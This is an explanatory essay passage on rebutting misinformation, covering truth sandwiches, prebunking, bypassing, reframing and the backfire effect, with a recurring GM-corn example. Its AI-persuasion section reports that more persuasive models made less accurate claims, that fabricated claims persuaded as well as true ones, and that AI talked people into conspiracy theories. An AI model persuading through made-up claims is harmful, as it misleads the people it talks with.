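Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend a rebuttal in four parts: a fact, a warning that a myth is coming, an explanation of how the myth misleads, and the fact again. The plant scientist could use the format like this:

| Part | What it is for | What the scientist might say |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | To begin on the speaker's own terms | "People with food allergies can eat this corn as safely as any other corn." |
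| Warning | To put listeners on guard before she states the claim, once | "There is a myth that it causes severe allergic reactions." |
| Fallacy | To show how the claim misleads | "Scientists did once move an allergen from a nut into a soya bean. Tests caught it, and regulators never approved it. The myth treats a danger that we test for as if it were in every GM crop." |
| Fact | To end on the truth and, if possible, supply another cause | "The GM foods on sale have no known allergic effects. If you react to a meal, ask your doctor to test for common causes such as nuts or shellfish." |

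Explaining the fallacy is a small technique rebuttal. Lewandowsky and colleagues give the example of the myth that modern climate change must be natural because the climate changed naturally in the past. They compare this reasoning to finding a murder victim and concluding that the death was natural because people have died of natural causes before. A reader who remembers this comparison can recognise the same mistake in other arguments.

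The format doesn't suit every subject. If the truth is too complicated to state in one sentence, Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest starting with why the myth is wrong.

They also want the debunker to state the myth, but only once and right beside the correction. This reverses the older advice to avoid mentioning it. They reason that people revise a belief when they notice that it conflicts with something they have just learned, and that they are more likely to notice if they have both in mind at once.

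Theoretical arguments support different formats for a correction. If people remember best what they heard last, the correction should follow the myth. If the first thing they hear colours the rest, the fact should come first. If the main danger is making the myth more familiar, the speaker should give only the fact. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues compared these formats in four experiments in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (2021).

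In the first experiment, 588 Americans read a misleading article about the causes of climate change and then a correction. Whether the correction began with the myth or the fact made no difference to their general beliefs about the climate, but it did affect their estimates of how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Those estimates averaged 77% when the myth came first, 89% when the fact came first and 88% when the correction gave only the facts. Only this result clearly favoured leading with the fact, and it came from a single question. In the second experiment, 1,002 students on an online course watched lectures that put either the myth or the fact first, and learned equally well from both.

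The other two experiments covered myths about sleep, animals, hypnotism and other subjects, and left some of the myths uncorrected. All the correction formats reduced belief. Among 99 participants who answered immediately, the formats did not differ significantly. Among 197 students who answered one or three weeks later, putting the myth first worked slightly better than putting the fact first.

Corrections that gave only the facts did about as well as the standard ones in both experiments. For example, "Sleep is adversely affected by alcohol" replaced a statement that it is a myth that alcohol promotes sleep. This is very close to the positive counterspeech that Lepoutre recommends, so the result partly supports him. But leaving out the myth does not always work as well. Washington State University's *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation* describes an experiment in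 which 152 students who had seen misinformation read one of two articles. Those given "just the facts" kept more misconceptions than those whose article named and refuted the false claims. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (2025), which combines many controlled experiments, also found an advantage for refutations.

A likely reason for the disagreement is that the sentence about alcohol flatly contradicts the myth, so readers can hardly miss the conflict, whereas a general article about a scientific subject may leave them to work out which of their beliefs it rules out. If so, the scientist can leave out the allergy claim as long as what she says plainly contradicts it.

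Lakoff's truth sandwich places a false claim between two statements of fact. In *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Butler and Rapp (2025) compared it with a plainer format that began with the myth and then gave the facts. Their two experiments used false claims about cancer and had 1,046 participants.

The *Supplementary Materials for Truth Sandwich* give the wording of both versions. For the claim that sharks do not get cancer, the sandwich began with a biologist's finding that sharks get many kinds of cancer. It then stated the claim, labelled it false, and traced it to a 1992 book whose author was making money from shark cartilage pills. It ended with studies in which the pills did not improve cancer survival. The plain version contained the same sentences but opened with the claim, so the test isolated the effect of order.

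Both versions greatly reduced belief, and the sandwich had no advantage either immediately or two weeks later. The same was true of participants most inclined towards alternative medicine. The researchers also asked that group indirect questions to test whether they still reasoned from the false claims. After two weeks, neither format had a reliable effect on the answers, even though both had reduced belief in the claims themselves. A speaker would therefore do better to spend her time finding a good explanation than arranging the sentences around it.

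### Refuting a claim in advance

Some rebuttals have problems because they come too late. In the early 1960s, the American psychologist William McGuire suggested that people could build up resistance to persuasion much as they do to a disease. He studied beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People who had never heard an argument against these beliefs had no practice in defending them, so a strong attack could greatly weaken their confidence. McGuire found that people resisted better if they had first read weak arguments against the belief along with refutations than if they had read only arguments in its favour.

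Modern inoculation, or prebunking, still consists mainly of a warning that somebody may try to mislead you and a refutation of what they are likely to say. Van der Linden and colleagues distinguish issue-based inoculation, which deals with a particular claim, from technique-based inoculation, which teaches people to recognise a misleading method. The scientist could use the issue-based kind by speaking before the parent and explaining why the allergy claim was wrong. For the technique-based kind, she might show the audience how the tobacco industry used fake experts to create the appearance of a scientific debate about smoking. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite an experiment in which learning about this tactic made people more resistant to it in arguments about climate change.

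Technique-based inoculation partly answers the complaint that refuting nonsense takes more work than producing it, because one lesson can cover claims nobody has made yet. The lesson can be a text, a video or a game in which players have to come up with their own counterarguments. According to van der Linden and colleagues, the effects last at least a week and can last three months or more with brief reminders.

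Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which people agreed to take part. In the best-known field test, researchers showed short inoculation videos as advertisements on YouTube. Viewers became better at recognising manipulation techniques in headlines. The researchers could not find out whether those viewers then watched or shared misleading material less often, because social media companies seldom release such data.

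In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) tested whether a 30-second video on emotional manipulation changed what people posted or shared on Twitter, now X. They targeted 967,640 users with advertisements containing either that video or an unrelated one about how children learn, and found no meaningful change. But the platform showed the advertisements to only a random portion of the targeted users, and many of those never saw the video. Only about 7.5% of the targeted users could have seen one, and the researchers did not know which users they were, so even a useful effect would probably have been too diluted to detect.

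The data were also noisy enough to produce false successes. When Roozenbeek and colleagues compared different periods before and after the campaign began, from an hour to several days, they got different significant results, some in opposite directions. A researcher who reported only one period could have concluded that the video worked or that it made things worse. We therefore have very little evidence about whether inoculation changes what people do online, though there is good evidence that it helps them recognize manipulation.

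Warning people about a claim's source may not protect them from the claim. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave people a biased article, written with ChatGPT, arguing that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some participants first read a passage explaining that AI systems can absorb human biases and make things up. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. In a second experiment, correcting the article's content did reduce this influence, and the warning and correction together eliminated it. This suggests that the scientist has to explain what is wrong with her opponent's argument, and should not rely on telling people to distrust the opponent.

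Van der Linden and colleagues note that some versions of inoculation also slightly lower people's trust in ambiguous but real news. However, a recent meta-analysis found that, overall, inoculation improves people's ability to tell true from false.

### Evidence from conversations with AI

In most experiments on rebuttal, everyone reads the same short correction, whatever their reasons for believing the claim. Chatbots have let researchers test something closer to a patient, well-informed opponent who answers each person individually.

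Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. An AI model then argued with them about that evidence over three rounds. Participants' belief fell by about a fifth on average, compared with people who discussed something unrelated, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 99.2% of them true. Conspiracy theories are often part of a person's identity, so this is strong evidence that facts can weaken committed believers' views when they address the reasons those people have for believing. Most participants still kept much of their belief.

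The following year, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested which approach to persuasion works best. According to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 AI models, and their attitudes moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages, depending on the model.

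The researchers told the models to use different strategies. Some relied on facts and evidence, while others used stories, appeals to the listener's own moral values (moral reframing), or deep canvassing, in which a persuader asks about people's experiences and listens before making a case. Giving information worked best. Because the alternatives were tested on the same audience and issues, this is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that facts are a weak way to persuade people. However, the models and instructions that were more persuasive also tended to produce less accurate statements.

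*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts in 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the experiments on attitudes, each participant rated a UK policy from 0 to 100 and discussed it by text with a human or an AI, usually for about 14 minutes, without being told which it was. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. The table shows the average change in attitude relative to the change among people who chatted about something non-political.

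| Persuader | Points moved (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

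The AI normally replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the gap between it and the coached debaters closed, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Across 13 groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. These results count against Cook and Lewandowsky's old warning about using too many arguments, although the conversations were about policies, not correcting false claims. We also cannot be sure that the number of claims itself persuaded people, because the researchers changed the length and speed of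 the messages, not the number of claims alone. They point out that a long list of arguments might simply make a case look strong.

Accuracy mattered surprisingly little. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI talked people into conspiracy theories. The AI evidence therefore supports answering with plenty of facts, but it doesn't show that the truthful side will win. Making up a dozen claims about GM corn may help an opponent as much as citing a dozen true ones helps a scientist.

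### How much of this carries over to human debate

The scientist can't make 37 claims in a few minutes, and even the AI lost its advantage when it had to work at a human pace. The narrower lesson she can take from these experiments is to give more than one specific reason and to address whatever actually convinced her listeners. She will have to do this with an opponent in the room and perhaps a hundred people who believe the claim for different reasons.

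People may also be easier to persuade when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion with an AI, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in the pilot studies thought that an AI had no real opinions or that its position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to convince it.

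If this holds for conspiracy theories, a human who used the same words as Costello and colleagues' AI would probably persuade people less, because participants in that experiment knew they were talking to an AI. That knowledge explains less of the AI's success against the debaters, since the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human, although some may have guessed from the long, instant replies. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those replies may also have left people less time to think of objections, whereas the parent at a public meeting will think of some.

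Most of the effect also wore off. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and that the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, the AI was much better than professional canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. By contrast, the reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted throughout the two months that Costello and colleagues followed it. People may hold on to a specific answer to their own reasons more easily than to a general argument for a policy, but this is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in their subjects and in how long the researchers waited.

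Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, doubts that persuasive AI will be as influential in the real world as these results suggest. Participants in the experiments are paid to sit down and talk, but a campaigner first has to get people's attention, which Simon considers harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. That is cheaper, but not dramatically so. At the public meeting, the scientist already has the audience's attention, though she may have it for only two minutes.

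## The case for changing the question

The scientist has two minutes at the public meeting, enough for one subject. If she covers the allergy tests well, the parent may stop believing that GM corn causes allergic reactions but still want it banned. Advocates of reframing would have her address the parent's wish for a ban instead.

Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation* that researchers have paid too much attention to whether people think a claim is accurate, and too little to whether it changes their attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A reply can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, and bypassing is the clearest example.

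### How an attitude can change while a false belief stays

If the parent's dislike of GM food rested only on the allergy belief, correcting that belief would be the only way to change it. But Calabrese and Albarracín point out that an attitude can rest on many beliefs, only a few of which a person can keep in mind at once. Such an attitude depends partly on which beliefs are active at the time, so a speaker can change it by bringing up a different one. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Instead of refuting misinformation head on, try bypassing it*, Albarracín gives the example of a person who fears that vaccines cause autism but also holds more favourable beliefs about them.

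The psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen expressed the general idea as a sum, known as the expectancy-value model. For each outcome that comes readily to mind, multiply how likely the person thinks it is by how good or bad they consider it, then add up the results. Attention is a matter of degree, so it helps to give each belief a weight as well:

*A* = *w*₁*b*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*b*ₙ*e*ₙ

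Here *A* is the attitude, *b* is the probability the person gives to an outcome (from 0 to 1), *e* is how bad or good the outcome would be (from −5 to +5), and *w* is the share of the person's attention that the belief gets. The shares add up to 1. Suppose the parent at the meeting holds three beliefs about GM corn:

| Belief | Probability (*b*) | Evaluation (*e*) | *b* × *e* | Attention (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
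| It causes severe allergic reactions | 0.8 | −5 | −4 | 0.8 |
| It helps to relieve hunger | 0.6 | +5 | +3 | 0.1 |
| It gives seed companies more power | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | 0.1 |

The parent's attitude is 0.8 × (−4) + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × (−1), which comes to −3.0.

A rebuttal changes *b*. If the scientist lowers the parent's estimate of the probability of allergic reactions from 0.8 to 0.4, the first product shrinks from −4 to −2 and the attitude improves to −1.4. If she talks about hunger instead, she is bypassing the claim, which changes *w*. The parent's attention to allergies might fall to 0.6 and attention to hunger rise to 0.3, giving an attitude of −1.6. This reduces the parent's dislike almost as much as the rebuttal did, but the parent still thinks allergic reactions are just as likely as before. Doing both would bring the attitude to −0.4.

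The improvement from bypassing is easier to lose. If someone at the meeting brings up allergies again and the parent's attention returns to where it was, the parent's attitude goes back to −3.0. A parent who had accepted the rebuttal would stay at −1.4.

These numbers are invented, and nobody supposes that people do this arithmetic, but the weights matter. Lee and Albarracín complain that earlier models described people as adding up their beliefs but didn't fully consider which beliefs were active. If every belief always counted in full, reminding the parent of something they already believed about hunger would achieve nothing, and the scientist could bypass the claim only by telling the parent something new.

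### Three experiments on GM food

Calabrese and Albarracín tested both a familiar belief and a new one. Their first experiment used the article on hunger, a topic most participants had probably heard something about. The bypassing article in the second experiment, with 303 people, and the third, with 772 people who roughly matched the American population, explained how GM crops could help save bees. For example, crops that need less ploughing could leave insects more places to nest.

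The articles were all just over 200 words. The corrections were of the better kind, giving evidence against the false claim and another explanation for what had happened. In the first experiment, the people who got no reply read nothing after the false claim. In the other two experiments, they read an article about airports so that everyone read about the same amount.

The main question was how likely participants were to support restrictions on producing GM food, from 1 (not at all likely) to 5 (extremely likely). The table gives the average answers, along with belief in the false claim. The first two experiments measured belief on a scale from 1 to 5, and the third asked people to agree or disagree.

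| | Bypassing | Correction | No reply | Never read the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: support for restrictions | 2.19 | 2.26 | 2.63 | – |
| Experiment 1: belief that the corn causes allergic reactions | 2.18 | 1.61 | 2.27 | – |
| Experiment 2: support for restrictions | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.98 | – |
| Experiment 2: belief that the corn causes allergic reactions | 2.47 | 1.84 | 2.96 | – |
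| Experiment 3: support for restrictions | 3.27 | 3.29 | 3.58 | 3.08 |
| Experiment 3: belief that the corn speeds up tumours | 81% | 56% | 76% | 59% |

Bypassing and correction reduced support for restrictions by nearly the same amount in each experiment, between about a quarter and two fifths of a standard deviation. In the third experiment, the tumour claim raised support from 3.08 to 3.58, and either reply removed about three fifths of that increase, leaving a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Attitudes to the restrictions followed the same pattern, averaging 5.34 on a scale from 1 to 7 among people who got no reply and 4.89 after either reply.

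In the third experiment, 81% of the people who read about bees still believed the tumour claim, compared with 56% of those who read the correction. The 81% is not reliably higher than the 76% among people who got no reply, so we shouldn't conclude that bypassing strengthened the belief. It mostly left the belief unchanged, which is an obvious objection to using it.

In the second experiment, though, the bee article lowered belief in the allergy claim somewhat, from 2.96 to 2.47. Perhaps learning something good about GM crops made people more doubtful about the bad news. Lee and Albarracín say that attitudes can influence beliefs this way, usually weakly. But the other two experiments showed no such drop, so it may have been due to chance.

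The hunger article reduced support for restrictions by reminding people of a possible benefit of GM food. Its readers believed about as strongly as other participants that GM food could relieve hunger (3.39 out of 5, compared with 3.22 with no reply and 3.42 after a correction). The weighted sum predicts this drop in support if attention changes and belief does not. The bee article instead taught people something new. In the third experiment, 72% of its readers agreed that GM crops could help bees, compared with 38% of those who got no reply, and support for restrictions fell by about as much as in the first experiment.

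Each group had only about 100 to 200 people, so the experiments cannot rule out a modest difference between bypassing and correction, but the averages were so close in all three that any difference is probably small. Also, nobody read about bees without first reading a false claim, so we cannot tell whether the bee article weakened the claim's influence or would have made people like GM food more even if they had never read the claim. This may not matter to a campaigner, but it matters if we want to call bypassing a remedy for misinformation rather than ordinary persuasion.

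Bypassing also requires that the alternative information be true. Calabrese and Albarracín admit that the benefits for hunger and bees are less certain than a short article can convey, since expensive seeds and corporate control of seeds could limit them. The scientist can fairly tell the meeting that some GM crops could help pollinators, but the claim that GM corn will save the bees would be as open to doubt as the one she is answering.

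### When bypassing works better than correction

Javier Granados Samayoa, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Albarracín studied when one method works better than the other. They ran six preregistered experiments, meaning they publicly recorded their plans before collecting the data. In *Bypassing versus correcting misinformation* (2024), they report that bypassing generally changed attitudes and intentions more than correction did. According to Lee and Albarracín, these experiments used short messages written as news headlines and tested both kinds of reply on the same participants.

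Bypassing did significantly better than correction among people who were thinking about accuracy when they first saw the false claim, but it had no advantage among people who had formed an attitude straight away. Someone who reads that GM food is a health risk can form a belief about whether this is true without deciding whether GM food is good or bad. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín found that the difference between the two groups did not come from how deeply people thought about the information.

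They think the explanation is probably anchoring, in which a first judgement pulls later ones towards it. A person who has only considered whether the claim is true has to form an attitude when asked for one, and draws on both the favourable information and the false claim, even after a correction. But a person who has already decided that GM food is bad starts from that judgement and adjusts it a little.

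In the earlier example, suppose that a bare denial lowers the parent's estimate of the probability of allergic reactions only from 0.8 to 0.7. This gives an attitude of −2.6, while bypassing still gives −1.6, one point higher. Now suppose the parent had already settled on −3.0, and that this initial attitude makes up 70% of the final one. The final attitude is then about −2.9 after the denial and about −2.6 after bypassing. Bypassing still does better, but only by 0.3 points, which an experiment could easily miss.

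The corrections in these experiments were bare denials, which defenders of rebuttal already advise against, so the results don't count against rebuttal in general. When Calabrese and Albarracín used a detailed correction, bypassing was only as effective as the correction. The two sets of experiments also differed in message length and in other ways, so we can't be sure that the weaker correction explains the difference in results. But a speaker with time to give a detailed correction has little reason to expect bypassing to work better.

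In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Is 'Bypassing' a Better Way to Battle Misinformation?*, Albarracín cautions that the results do not show that bypassing is superior in all circumstances. Some of the publicity was less careful. Axios' *The new way to talk to people you disagree with* (2024) applied the research to Thanksgiving dinner, advising readers to talk about the benefits of balanced media with a relative who complains about the lying news media, rather than argue point by point. But the experiments used headlines rather than conversations with relatives, and a relative could agree that balanced media would be good and still keep complaining.

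Lee and Albarracín conclude that bypassing may be especially useful when people have not yet formed an attitude, or when their attitude is not on their minds. This is hard to reconcile with Calabrese and Albarracín's earlier suggestion that bypassing might work best on people with strong negative attitudes to GM food, because a correction could threaten their identity. Those people have already formed an attitude, which is the situation in which bypassing lost its advantage. However, an attitude formed on reading a headline is quite different from one held for years, so the question remains open. For now, the scientist has better reason to expect the hunger argument to work on undecided onlookers than on the parent.

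Bypassing may also help against claims that are hard to refute. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory can treat missing evidence as part of the cover-up, but may still listen to information on another subject. *Beyond Correction*, a conference poster by Granados Samayoa and Albarracin (2023), reported that bypassing was as effective as correction at changing attitudes and policy support after people had encountered conspiracy theories.

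Lee and Albarracín suggest that bypassing might outperform correction for beliefs about whether something exists or happened, such as that drug companies fabricated the pandemic. They distinguish these from beliefs about outcomes, such as that a vaccine causes severe side effects. An outcome belief leads to a decision in a couple of steps: the vaccine is harmful, so I won't take it. An existence belief needs a longer chain of reasoning. On average, outcome beliefs have a correlation of 0.30 with behaviour, and existence beliefs only 0.12, so correcting a conspiracy theory may change little that people do. Most bypassing experiments have used outcome beliefs, so bypassing's advantage for existence beliefs is still a prediction.

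A speaker can combine correction with bypassing. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence Chatbots to Employ Bypassing and Correction Strategies*, Calabrese, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied false claims about contraception. On Reddit, they found people already using correction, bypassing and a combination of the two, and these replies were more engaging than others. In an experiment with AI chatbots, the chatbot that combined the two methods reduced belief in the false claims and, compared with the control conditions, improved what the researchers call recommendation intentions.

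Participants also found the combined chatbot warmer and more competent than one that only corrected them, and they felt less reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is pushing them. This suggests that the favourable information may make a correction easier to accept, as well as giving people a separate reason to view the technology favourably. The scientist could similarly cover the allergy tests in one sentence and use the rest of her time to explain what the corn is for.

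### What could undo the effect

Calabrese and Albarracín measured attitudes after only a short delay, so they do not know whether the effect of an article about bees would last a month. The weighted sum gives some reason to doubt that it would, since people lose attention more easily than beliefs. They also suggest testing bypassing when people receive several messages, as they normally would in a public dispute.

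They also did not measure behaviour. Participants said how likely they were to support restrictions, but they did not vote on any, and nobody recorded what they bought. In December 2025, Lee and Albarracín still said that researchers should test whether bypassing changes behaviour. This gap is more serious for bypassing than for correction, because the argument for bypassing rests on its effects on people's attitudes and choices, not on making their beliefs more accurate.

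Calabrese and Albarracín also warn that bypassing may fail when the false claim is already prominent, because the speaker may be unable to draw attention away from it. At the meeting, the parent has just raised allergies in front of everyone. Talking about hunger might work better if the scientist spoke first, or if her audience had heard the rumour only in passing.

*You don't always have to debunk a false claim*, ScienceUpFirst's guide for science communicators, recommends choosing between correcting a claim and bypassing it according to the goal. Someone who wants to establish that vaccines do not cause harm might correct the false claim, while someone who wants to reinforce that vaccines save lives might bypass it. The guide adds that direct correction may still be the best tool in a public health emergency. This advice is sensible, though at a public meeting the scientist may have both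 goals at once.

All the bypassing experiments described above have Albarracín or Calabrese among their authors. That is normal for a new idea, but the history of the backfire effect is a good reason for other laboratories to repeat the experiments.

### Other ways of changing the question

People use "reframing" for several moves that differ from bypassing, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

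The simplest is to emphasise another consideration. A speaker might move the discussion of GM corn from health to the price of food, the environment or farmers' incomes. This changes *w* in the weighted sum, as bypassing does, but the new consideration doesn't have to favour the opposite conclusion. A critic whose allergy claim has failed can turn to the power of seed companies, which supports the same conclusion. The hunger article was both emphasis and bypassing, since it drew attention to a belief that people already held and that favoured GM food. The bee article went further and gave many people a new belief.

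Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to values that the listener holds, even if the speaker does not share them. The sociologist Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg developed the idea in studies of American politics. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), they observed that environmental messages usually focused on preventing harm, which liberals tend to emphasise more than conservatives do. They wrote a message about purity, describing how contaminated the environment had become and how important it was to clean it up. Conservatives who read it expressed more support for protecting the environment than those who read about harm, and their support no longer differed reliably from that of liberals.

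Their later paper *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) reported that people seldom do this on their own. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, only about 9% appealed to conservative values. When they asked conservatives to persuade liberals that English should be the official language of the United States, about 8% appealed to liberal values. Most people apparently give the reasons that persuaded them.

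In the weighted sum, moral reframing mainly adds an outcome with a large *e* for that listener. A parent who values purity may care little about yields but a good deal about insecticide, so the scientist could mention that insect-resistant corn can need less spraying. The same value could also count against the corn, since many people think of inserting a gene as a kind of contamination. Moral reframing is also not obviously better than plain information. In the experiments on AI persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, models that relied on facts and evidence were more persuasive than those that appealed to the listener's values.

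A more radical move is to ask who decides about the technology, and under what rules, instead of whether it is good or bad. The StarLink affair shows why someone might prefer this question. American regulators had approved StarLink, a GM corn, for animal feed but not for human food, yet it ended up in human food. A critic and a supporter of GM crops could agree that the controls had failed, and discuss separate storage, testing and liability without first settling whether the corn had made anyone ill.

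Changing the question means asking people to judge something else. In bypassing, the hunger article gives people a reason to like GM food, and it succeeds if their attitudes to GM food improve. If the scientist talks about who should approve new crops, the parent may change their opinion of regulators but not of GM corn. The bypassing experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether changing the question works. It might calm people by showing that somebody is in charge, or it might make them think the corn must be dangerous if it needs so many rules. It also depends on trust, because a parent who thinks seed companies control the regulators will not find an account of the approval process reassuring.

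### Competing frames for nuclear power and GM crops

Real disputes about technology contain many frames at once. In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced how these frames competed over nuclear power. They compared American television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 to the 1980s with opinion polls.

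For roughly the first two decades of civilian nuclear power, the dominant frame presented it as progress and opposing it as like opposing electricity. When part of the core of the Fermi reactor near Detroit melted in 1966, the accident attracted little attention. Gamson and Modigliani connect this to the lack of an established rival frame. After the 1973 oil embargo, supporters added a second frame, in which nuclear power meant independence from foreign oil.

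By then critics had several frames of their own. Some argued that nuclear power belonged to a wasteful, centralised way of life, and that society should choose a "soft path" of conservation and renewable energy. Others argued that reactors cost too much. In the "public accountability" frame, the issue was who controlled the industry, because profit-seeking companies ran it and officials failed to supervise them. In the "runaway" frame, people had started something they could no longer stop. Gamson and Modigliani also identified a "devil's bargain" frame, in which nuclear power brought real benefits now and terrible harm later.

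The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not settle which frame was right. Supporters who thought in terms of progress could say the safety systems had worked, because the plant released very little radiation. People who saw nuclear power as a runaway technology could call the same event a lucky escape. Both groups could accept the same measurements. Rebutting exaggerated claims about radiation would have improved the public's knowledge, but would not have answered people who objected to the cost or to the company that ran the plant.

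Gamson and Modigliani had no control over who saw which frame, so they could not show that a change in coverage caused a change in opinion. People may also have chosen frames that suited what they already thought. Researchers need experiments to find out how far frames change opinions and whether they still do so after a reply.

The communication researcher Matthew Nisbet built on this work, and on later studies of biotechnology, to list eight frames that recur in disputes about science. He set out the list in *Communicating Climate Change* (2009) and elsewhere. Nisbet stressed that people can use the same frame to support a technology, oppose it or take a neutral position. The table applies his list to GM crops, with invented examples of what each side might say.

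| Frame | A supporter might say | A critic might say |
|---|---|---|
| Social progress | "Better crops can feed more people." | "Farming should work with nature, not try to master it." |
| Economic development and competitiveness | "Our farmers will fall behind if they can't plant these." | "Countries that refuse GM grain will stop buying from us." |
| Morality and ethics | "It is wrong to keep a useful crop from poor farmers." | "Moving genes between species crosses a line." |
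| Scientific and technical uncertainty | "Expert panels have found no added risk to health." | "Nobody has followed consumers for long enough." |
| Pandora's box, or runaway science | "If we abandon this, we may be helpless against the next crop disease." | "Once these genes are in the wild, we can't call them back." |
| Public accountability and governance | "Independent regulators should decide, not activists." | "Companies should not be testing their own products." |
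| Middle way | "Approve the crops one at a time, and label them." | "Try newer methods of conventional breeding first." |
| Conflict and strategy | "The protesters are losing." | "The industry is on the defensive." |

The parent's allergy claim and the scientist's rebuttal both fall under scientific and technical uncertainty. The question of who decides falls under public accountability. Conflict and strategy is mostly a journalist's frame. A reporter who adopts it can describe the whole meeting without saying whether the corn is safe.

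Critics can still check the scientist's claims after she moves to another frame. If she talks about feeding the world, a well-prepared critic can correctly reply that American yields did not start growing faster after GM crops arrived, and she will need an answer.

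## Does a rebuttal raise belief or spread the claim?

Speakers often change the question because they expect a direct answer to make things worse. Researchers have tried for more than ten years to make rebuttals backfire, but they have seldom succeeded. They have corrected people on divisive subjects, waited weeks for them to forget the corrections, and denied claims that hardly anyone had heard.

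### Identity

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) ran the largest test of the identity argument. By the time the paper was published in 2019, they had run five experiments with more than 10,100 people. Participants read misleading statements by politicians from both main American parties, and some also read corrections. The 52 issues included polarised ones, on which people should be most defensive, but none of the corrections backfired.

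According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), the corrections moved liberals significantly towards the facts on 85% of the issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%. People resisted a correction more when it contradicted a politician who shared their politics, but the difference was not large.

An early draft included one backfire. Poynter (2016) reported that Wood and Porter had by then tested 36 issues on 8,100 people, and that the only backfire was again on the claim about Iraq's weapons. The backfire disappeared when they used simpler wording, as it had for Nyhan and Reifler in 2006. This makes it more likely that the complicated wording produced much of the original result.

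After the failed replication, the two pairs of researchers ran an experiment together. They corrected a statement by Donald Trump about crime, and people's beliefs about crime became more accurate whichever presidential candidate they supported (Nyhan, 2021, *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*). Nyhan now considers backfire effects extremely rare. He also objects to how others used the 2010 paper, which never claimed that all corrections do harm or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs last.

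Other researchers have had similar results. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, list eight studies that failed to find or repeat a backfire effect driven by people's worldview. The eight include *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017), which reports an attempt to replicate Nyhan and Reifler's work, and Schmid and Betsch's study of debates about dysomeria, an invented disease.

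People can accept a correction and still defend their political views. Nyhan describes studies in which people updated their factual beliefs but interpreted the facts to suit their side, for instance by changing whom they blamed, or said they distrusted the new information. The parent at the public meeting might accept the allergy tests and conclude that the seed company was lucky this time. Someone who noticed only the parent's continued hostility could easily mistake this for backfire.

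Most of this evidence concerns American party politics, and being a conservative is only a rough measure of how much someone cares about a claim. A few people whose identity centers on opposing GM food could still react badly to a rebuttal without changing the average for their political group. But the identity argument was supposed to explain why rebuttals fail with large groups of ordinary partisans, and rebuttals mostly don't fail with them.

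### Familiarity

Even the flu flyer did not backfire when other researchers tested it. Ecker and colleagues describe an experiment by Cameron and others, who gave some people the original myths-and-facts flyer and others only the facts. They measured people's knowledge beforehand and again a week later. Every version reduced misconceptions. The myths-and-facts version worked best, and the version that avoided repeating the myths worked worst.

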